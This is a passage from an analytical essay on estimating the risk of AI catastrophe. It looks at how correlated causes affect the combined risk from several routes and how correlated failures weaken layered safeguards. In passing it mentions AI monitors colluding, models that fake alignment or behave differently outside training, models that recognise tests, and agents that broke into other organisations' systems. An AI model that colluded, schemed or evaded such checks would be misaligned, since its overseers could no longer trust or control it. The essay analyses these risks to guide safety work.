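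So a lot depends on how competent humanity is. Soares thinks we are deep in a "competence-hole", and his main example is the American response to COVID-19, when the federal government banned private tests, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and told citizens not to use it. He doubts that a warning from AI would make people behave better, given how they handled the warning from the pandemic. But the same government helped pay for vaccines that were ready within a year, so its competence varied a lot between tasks. The record on AI is also mixed. Companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

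Soares also suspects that people are too hopeful about the parts of the problem they know least. Engineers can see that the technical work is going badly but assume that someone is handling the policy, and policy experts assume the same about the technical work. If he is right, asking a different specialist about each part would give a gloomier answer than asking one person about everything.

A more serious weakness is that his 16 requirements may not all be necessary. Soares admits that a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run company. A disjunctive argument works only if each failure is fatal even when everything else goes well. That is hard to believe for some requirements, such as the one that the leading developer must not leak its research insights. If governments were sensible and researchers had solved alignment in time, a leak would probably do much less harm.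 If only eight of the 16 were necessary, the chance of survival in the independent example would rise from 2.8% to 17%, a much bigger change than correlation made.

### Variables outside the model

One commenter on Soares's argument said that a list of ways to fail isn't enough to justify such confidence, because something outside the list might make the whole model wrong. For example, deep learning could stop improving for decades, computers could stop getting cheaper, regulation could cripple AI research, or alignment could turn out to be easy.

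The commenter compared Soares's claim to the claim that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine this century. People are sure of that because the laws of physics rule out every design, including designs nobody has thought of, not because they can list many ways such a machine might fail. People can also be very confident that their next flight won't crash, because millions of flights land safely every year. No physical law or long record supports the case for AI ruin.

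Another commenter replied with estimates for these possibilities, giving less than 5% to deep learning stalling for decades and less than 10% each to effective regulation and to alignment being easy. He thought that if computing stopped getting cheaper, AGI would be delayed by only a few years. He then asked the first commenter to imagine a debate in 2015 about whether a badly programmed self-driving car would ever kill anyone. A sceptic could have listed similar reasons for doubt, such as the technology stalling or pedestrians proving easy to avoid, but would have been wrong to conclude that the chance was below 50%.

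The first commenter liked the analogy and said that only estimates above 90% needed a stronger argument. The two commenters were closer than they seemed, since the replier had already agreed that nobody could justify more than 95%. Even at their upper limits and with no overlap, his three percentages would add up to 25%, leaving a 75% chance of ruin.

The analogy with self-driving cars makes ruin look easier than it is. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but such cars have a new chance to kill someone on every trip, and one mistake is enough. An AI takeover has to overcome people who are trying to stop it. The percentages also cover only the possibilities someone thought to mention, while the first commenter was worried about unknown ones as well.

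Some of these outside variables, such as a long halt in AI progress, would affect all four routes, so adding more routes doesn't remove uncertainty about those variables.

### What the objection leaves standing

Correlation makes little difference to someone who already believes that the driver is bad. In the moderate version, a bad driver gives each route a 34% chance, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 81%. If she is only 90% sure that the driver is bad, the objection lowers her estimate from 77.1%, which assumes that the routes are independent, to 73.7%.

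This reply is only as strong as her reasons for being sure that conditions are bad, and she must use her figures consistently. If she uses 34% for each route, she has assumed that companies are racing or that institutions are weak, and a critic can fairly ask how she knows. The 10% figure already includes the possibility that things are going well, so if she uses it, she can't multiply as if she knew they were going badly. And if "bad" covers everything from mild haste to panic, the routes are still somewhat correlated even given her certainty.

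Correlation also can't lower the total below the chance of the most likely route, and most people would find even 10% alarming. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the objection shows that AI is safe, but it doesn't support the argument from many routes, because if the total were only just above 10%, the other three routes would have added almost nothing. The minimum also depends on the estimate for misalignment, so a general doubt about whether AI will become very capable would lower it.

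A shared driver may make each route more likely. Suppose a forecaster who has never thought about racing gives each route a 2% chance, for a total of 7.8%. She then learns of a 25% chance of a hard race, which would raise each route to 34%. Each route now has a 10% chance overall, and the total is 26.1%. Discovering the shared cause has more than tripled her estimate, even though the routes are now correlated. But if she had already allowed for racing, for example by starting at 10% because she had read about races between companies, she can't raise her figure again for the same reason.

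The same point helps Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who claim both that their five risks are independent and that racing increases many of them. The objection counts against the first claim, but their case against racing relies more on the second, and it is stronger if racing is a shared cause of the risks. If racing were the shared cause in the moderate version, the chance of catastrophe would be 81% in a world with a hard race and 7.8% in a world without one. If racing affected none of the risks, stopping it would not reduce them.

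### Correlated routes and correlated safeguards

So far, correlation has lowered the total risk for any given set of route probabilities. With safeguards, correlated failures raise the risk when one working safeguard would be enough. Suppose the host is making a soufflé that collapses if either guest is late. Because Anna and Ben share a train, at least one of them is late on 15 evenings in a hundred instead of 19. Now suppose each guest brings a bottle of wine, and one bottle is enough. The host goes without wine only when both are late, and the shared train raises that from 1 evening in a hundred to 5.

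Soares thinks nearly all of the 16 things on his list have to go right, whereas any one of the ten safety techniques that Dung and Mai imagine is enough. If those ten always fail together, they give no more protection than one.

A single driver can make safeguards fail together and make several routes end in catastrophe together. In the next table, each safeguard has a 34% chance of failing if the driver is bad and a 2% chance if it is good, for an overall chance of 10%. A route ends in catastrophe only if all its safeguards fail. The table gives the chance that at least one of four routes ends in catastrophe.

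| Safeguards on each route | All failures independent | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34.4% | 26.1% |
| Two | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Three | 0.4% | 3.7% |

With one safeguard per route, the shared driver lowers the total, as the critic expects. With two, the shared driver more than doubles the total, because it raises each route's own chance from 1% to 2.9%. That would bring the total to 11.2% if the routes were independent, and the overlap between them reduces this by only 1.4 points. With three safeguards, the shared driver makes the total about nine times as high.

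It's uncertain how likely real safeguards are to fail together, but the signs aren't encouraging. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or AI systems colluding with each other. They judge that three of the cheapest techniques, training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system, are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. Human feedback avoids the other two, high cost and collusion, while the other two techniques avoid only high cost. Using all three therefore protects against no more of these conditions than using human feedback alone.

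Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal patterns directly and has nearly the opposite weaknesses. The only condition that clearly defeats both is a model learning to behave well in training but not elsewhere.

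The cheap techniques are so similar because they all build on the standard way of training language models. More unusual designs may fail under different conditions, but they cost more, and Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for them for fear of falling behind. Racing could therefore make safeguards more alike as well as weaker.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They count a technique as vulnerable to a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so the number of shared conditions doesn't show how often the techniques would fail together.

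Software engineering offers more direct evidence. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs for the same task would fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the programs failed at the same time significantly more often than independence would predict. People with similar training tend to misread the same instructions in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. It also cites evidence that the errors of different models often become more correlated as the models become more capable. A company that uses one AI to check another might therefore get less protection as its systems become more dangerous.

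Barak is more hopeful about AI monitors. He thinks current models misbehave by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it too eagerly, not by secretly working towards an unrelated goal. If so, a model doing a task and a model monitoring it are unlikely to conspire, and adding monitors makes it more likely that one will notice a problem. He accepts that extra monitors would be useless if they all colluded, and that more capable models might start to scheme.

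Even correlated safeguards are worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* notes that using several programs can make a system more reliable even when their failures aren't independent. In the table, a second safeguard on each route cuts the total from 26.1% to 9.8% despite the shared driver. Someone who assumed that all the failures were independent would expect 3.9%, underestimating the risk by more than half.

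### Who should change their estimate

People have the most reason to lower their estimate if they are unsure about the drivers, gave many routes separate probabilities, and combined them as if the routes were independent. The error grows with the number of routes. With ten routes at 10% each, assuming independence gives a total of 65%, while the moderate driver gives 38%, a difference of 27 points. With four routes, the difference is 8 points.

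Other forecasters have little or no reason to lower their estimates. Soares's figure comes from one route, so overlap between misalignment and misuse doesn't affect it, although critics can dispute how he arrived at it. A forecaster who estimated each route on the assumption that the earlier ones had been avoided has already allowed for correlation, provided she really imagined that situation. Someone adding up expected deaths across routes can also ignore correlation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses can be added whether or not they are independent, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice and each estimate allows for the effects of the others.

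People who assume that safeguards fail independently should raise their estimates of the risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of losing control of its model at one in a million, because six safeguards would all have to fail and each has a 10% chance of failing. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all six, such as a model that recognises every test, the real chance is at least 1%, which is ten thousand times the company's figure. A forecaster should make this correction before considering how the routes overlap.
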